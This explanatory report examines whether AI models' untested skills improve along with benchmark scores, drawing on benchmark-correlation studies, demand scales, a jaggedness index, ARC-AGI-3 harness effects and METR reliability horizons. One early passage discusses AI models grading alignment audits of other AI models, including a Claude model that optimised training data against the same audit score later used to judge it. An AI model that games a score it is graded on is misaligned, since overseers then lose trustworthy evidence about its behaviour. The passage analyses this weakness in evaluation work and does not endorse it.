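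The methods may have made the models less capable. Anthropic's summary says they didn't, which Chen and colleagues checked with three benchmarks. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, scores fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. With only 200 questions, the check couldn't reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points, so every method passed. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 times. The ten cases share five starting models and the same questions, which makes the true odds less extreme, but a real loss still seems likely. Skills outside the three benchmarks could also have declined unnoticed.

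These results don't contradict Bowkis and colleagues, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that benchmarks can measure. They write that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", determines whether a fix works, and that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because a program scored each one, but no program can score answers to the question of whether ten papers share a hidden flaw.

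The researchers still relied on their own judgement to choose the benchmarks. They read about 25 examples and 25 answers from each one before accepting it, then had to assume that it represented behaviour in real use. The evidence may also have some of the blind spots that Bowkis and colleagues describe, because Claude models proposed the methods, checked the agents' code, and conducted and graded the Petri conversations.

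This matters most in the experiment closest to commercial practice, in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The model trained on that data scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, and the released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Sonnet used only about 2,400 training examples, but it had been trying to raise that same audit score.

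## Whether unmeasured skills rise with measured ones

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as coding and mathematics. If skills this different improve together, untested skills may be improving too, which is the best reason to doubt that narrow optimisation causes a general shortfall.

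Benchmark results agree partly because they compare old models with new ones. The METR time horizons in Epoch's data cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.5 would score higher on almost any test. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

### How researchers extract a common factor

The usual way to summarise a table of scores is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, known as the first component. It then finds another weighted sum, unrelated to the first component, that captures as much as possible of what is left. If every pair of *K* benchmarks has the same correlation *r*, the first component's share of the variation is

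(1 + (*K* − 1) × *r*) / *K*.

For five unrelated benchmarks the share is 1/5, or 20%. With correlations of 0.5 it is 60%, and with perfect correlations it is 100%.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first principal component captures about half of the variation in the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one measure of general capability. The component's weights are all positive and fairly even (0.30 for GPQA Diamond and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified, for example), so a model that scores high on it does well on most of the benchmarks. Few models had scores on every benchmark, so Epoch estimated each missing score from five similar models. This may exaggerate the component's share of the variation, because it assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks would have similar scores on the others.

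Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used only the 19 models with published scores on each of five well-known benchmarks, so he had no missing scores to fill in. The first component captured 90% of the variation in scores. The usual figure for human intelligence tests is 40–60%, and an earlier study of 591 language models by Ilić and Gignac found about 66%.

To remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only the amount by which each model beat or missed the line. The average correlation was still 0.71, and the first component captured 77% of the variation, matching the formula's result of (1 + 4 × 0.71)/5 = 0.77. So the improvement of models over time doesn't fully explain the common factor. Size could still explain part of it, since a large model tends to beat a small one from the same month on most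 tests.

Krakauer also argues that the common factor is weakening as models specialise. On four of the benchmarks, its share was 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change.

His other evidence for specialisation is that, once he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. Most of this is a result of the arithmetic. The component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must then be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this produces an average correlation of about −0.25 even if no skill trades off against another.

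### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce the same correlations. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at very different tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want models that can do many things. Skills that nobody measures would improve without targeted work in the deep world, but in the contingent world they would improve only if someone had another reason to work on them.

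The second component in Epoch's analysis slightly supports the contingent world. It gives positive weights to tests of agents that use software, and negative weights to tests of vision and to the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models weren't also exceptional at advanced mathematics. However, the component was barely larger than expected from random data.

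Developers pay for specialised data and for practice environments in particular industries. This is further evidence for the contingent world, because such spending would be less necessary if one ability governed everything. But it may also be the cheapest way to raise a general ability. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* still listed the reason for the correlations as an open question.

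### Skills missing from the table

A correlation can only include tasks that somebody has scored. Suppose developers work on everything covered by 17 benchmarks and ignore 100 other skills. Scores on the 17 benchmarks would correlate just as strongly whether the other skills improved or stayed the same.

This selection could also work in the other direction. Epoch suspects that benchmarks on which the top models do badly attract more attention. If so, the table may overrepresent known weaknesses, although developers can start working on them as soon as a benchmark that reveals them appears.

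A fairer test would measure an unusual skill that developers hadn't trained for and check whether it rose with general capability. Outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual for it. Two results from Epoch come close to this test. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, although developers probably didn't train on that game. On MirrorCode, where models have to rebuild large software packages, they do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones.

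Both results suggest that training carries over to new material. But puzzles and software are close to the verifiable tasks that developers reward. Epoch is much less sure how far the gains extend to tasks that are harder to check.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar questions

Another approach is to measure what a task requires and use that to predict whether a model will succeed. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 scales for this, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural sciences and understanding other people's minds. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 to 5 or more. Its ratings largely agreed with those of five people who rated a sample of the questions.

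The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Unlike a principal component, this value doesn't depend on which other models are in the study. That matters because, according to the *ADELE technical blog*, one factor study found three factors behind language models' scores and another found only one.

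The method can explain why one model's scores vary so much. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of a set of olympiad problems called OlymMATH, and 13.3% on the hard part. All three are supposed to test mathematical reasoning, but the hard problems require more of it, so the 13.3% isn't a shortfall.

For each model, Zhou and colleagues also trained a program that uses a question's ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. They used AUC, the measure applied to Epic's sepsis model, to assess how well these estimates separate right answers from wrong ones.

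| Questions | AUC | Average gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| From tasks used to train the program | 0.84 | 1 point |
| From tasks left out of its training | 0.81 | 2 points |
| From benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 | 4 points |

If success on a new benchmark were unrelated to success on the old ones, the AUC in the last row would be about 0.5. The 4-point gap is more relevant to shortfalls because it shows that predictions for new benchmarks weren't far too optimistic overall. But it is an average, so it could hide a bad result on one benchmark.

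The left-out benchmarks were new only to the prediction program, since they were existing tests that the developers of the 15 models may have trained for. The scales also exclude images and only partly cover skills such as navigation, so the study doesn't show whether one could have predicted how badly models read clocks.

Zhou and colleagues found more direct evidence that gains can spread to other skills. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 and the small versions of R1, were better than ordinary models at logic and mathematics, and at understanding minds and social situations. Social skill is much harder for a program to check than mathematics. But nobody outside OpenAI knows everything o1 was trained on, so its social gains may not have come from mathematical training.

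Two benchmarks may also correlate because they share a demand that neither was supposed to measure. According to the ratings, each of the 20 benchmarks either failed to test the full range of the abilities in its description or made substantial demands on other abilities, or both. MedCalcBench, for instance, is meant to test medical calculation but mostly tests whether a model can pick details out of a long text.

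### A single number for jaggedness

Correlations show whether models that are better at one task are better at another. They don't show how uneven a particular model is. At Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed a jaggedness index for this purpose. For each task, they calculate how far the model's score is from the human average:

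*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation.

The index is the standard deviation of a model's *z* values, each limited to the range from −3 to 3 so that one extreme result can't dominate. A model that scores two standard deviations above the human average on every task has an index of 0, and so does one that scores two below it on every task.

Their example uses AIME 2025, the mathematics competition, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. People averaged 6.24 out of 15 on AIME with a standard deviation of 3.5, and 64.2% on the puzzles with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 and 41%, so its *z* values are

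(13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99

(41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02.

Their average is 0.49, and each value is about 1.50 from it, so the index is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 and 75%, which gives *z* values of 2.29 and 0.47 and an index of 0.91. On these two tests, the newer model is better and less jagged, mainly because it improved so much on the puzzles.

Morris and colleagues present this only as an illustration of the method. Two benchmarks can't reveal weaknesses on tasks they don't measure. If both models scored two standard deviations below people on a third task, adding it would raise the index to 1.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.76 for Gemini 3 Pro, making the newer model slightly more jagged than the older one.

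The comparison also depends on who sets the human baseline. People who enter AIME are much better at mathematics than the general public, while the human average on the puzzles comes from a broader group. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%, far above the 64.2% in the example. Against that baseline, both Gemini models would score well below people on the puzzles.

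Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's benchmark profile with the unevenness users experience. A large difference could mean that the benchmarks missed a task, or that users don't know how to get the best from the model.

### A neglected skill after it gets a benchmark

Researchers can use the ARC-AGI benchmarks to follow a skill from when it is first measured. The tasks are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the system must work out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. In ARC-AGI-3, it must discover how small two-dimensional games work by playing them.

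When ARC Prize, the organisation behind the series, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That score used ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the games. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness. By November, three developers had models at or near 100%. The table shows some of the scores in ARC Prize's *Results*.

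| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

The lower half of the table suggests that a skill does not automatically rise with similar skills that are measured. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, solves more than four fifths of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scores under 3% on the games. A rank correlation would not show this gap, because all seven models rank in much the same order on both tests.

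The table also compares developers on an older test and a newer one. A developer that had trained its models narrowly for established benchmarks should do much worse on the newer test. Epoch AI suggests that makers of open models, who have fewer resources, may concentrate on a few central subjects such as coding and neglect the rest. DeepSeek's result fits this explanation, but so does that of Haiku 5.5, a model from the same developer as Fable 5.2. Haiku and DeepSeek's Flash are smaller, cheaper models, so size may matter more than the developer's choice of training. The scores may also come from different harnesses.

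### Learned, targeted or elicited

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 has at least three possible explanations. Models may have learned a general skill from other training, developers may have trained them for this kind of game, or better software may have let them use a skill they already had.

Better software explains part of it. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how similar settings affected GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels with these settings.

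The harness mattered more for Astra than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than in the standard harness with reasoning at the maximum. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at $18,817 compared with about $26,000. A poor score in the standard harness can therefore partly reflect what the software let the model remember.

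Software can't explain the whole rise, because in the same standard harness Sol scored 7.8% and the newer model, Astra, scored 62.7%. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, as TNW and others did at first, combines the effects of the newer model and the software.

It is much harder to tell whether Astra learned a general skill or practised for the test. ARC Prize reports top scores only on tasks that it keeps at least partly private, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. But a developer could still build similar games and use them for reinforcement learning, because a program can check whether a model has won. Outsiders have targeted the test, though this doesn't show that OpenAI did. ARC Prize awarded $37,500 in a first round of prizes for open-source systems, and the winning system treated each game as a programming problem.

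Researchers could test this by giving the models new games that differ from ARC-AGI-3 as much as ARC-AGI-3 differs from ARC-AGI-2. Models that had learned to explore unfamiliar situations should do well from the start, while models that had practised one style of game should score lower than they did on ARC-AGI-3. Either way, a shortfall that looked almost total in March had disappeared from the best models by the autumn. This is weak evidence about skills that still have no benchmark, because the improvement came after people had started measuring.

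### Longer tasks and the risk of failure

Reliability could also lag behind a headline score, because a model can handle longer tasks and still fail too often for people to depend on it. Mineault and colleagues looked for this lag by comparing METR's usual time horizon, at a 50% success rate, with the horizon at 80%. Between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos, the 50% horizon rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, a factor of 240. The 80% horizon stayed at about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so it must have grown by a similar factor, from less than a minute to about three hours.

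The ratio can stay constant even as a model becomes more reliable at each step. Suppose a task consists of equal steps and a model completes each one with probability *p*. Its chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. If *p* is 99%, the model has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps and a 50% chance of completing 69, a ratio of 0.32. If *p* rises to 99.9%, the figures become 223 and 693, so the model can handle tasks about ten times as long, but the ratio is still 0.32.

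The ratio was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, as in this example. Since GPT-4 it has been nearer 0.2, which means that the risk of failure falls somewhat as a task goes on. Mineault and colleagues describe this with the curve

chance of success = 0.8^((*t*/*t*₈₀)^*k*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *t*₈₀ is the 80% horizon, and *k* is 1 if the risk of failure is constant. Recent models have a *k* of about 0.68. For people the researchers estimate a ratio of 0.04 and a *k* of 0.36.

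A lower *k* is an advantage on very long tasks. On tasks ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the curve gives a success rate of about 4% for recent models and 20% for people. Mineault and colleagues think people do better because they notice and correct their mistakes. They conclude that recent progress has come from fewer errors per step, and that models' ability to recover from errors has hardly changed since GPT-4.

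The ratio alone doesn't show whether models are more or less reliable than people on ordinary tasks. The human estimate assumes that people complete half of the tasks that take about 90 minutes, which puts their 80% horizon at about 4 minutes, far below the three hours for Mythos. So a low ratio can go with poor reliability on short tasks.

A 16-hour horizon may still disappoint someone who needs consistent results. If the curve holds at higher success rates, Mythos would complete 90% of tasks that take a person about an hour, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about two minutes. These figures extrapolate beyond the two success rates the researchers compared, and a few faulty tasks could easily distort them.

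The rest of the analysis is uncertain too. The human curve is based on only two figures, the 90-minute horizon and a success rate of about 20% at 16 hours. Sixteen hours is near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, so the ratio for Mythos is less certain than those for earlier models. The change at GPT-4 coincided with much more extensive post-training. Mineault and colleagues suspect this was the cause, but they didn't test it by comparing versions of one model. Both horizons come from the same set of mostly software tasks, so the steady ratio can't show whether reliability has kept pace in other kinds of work.
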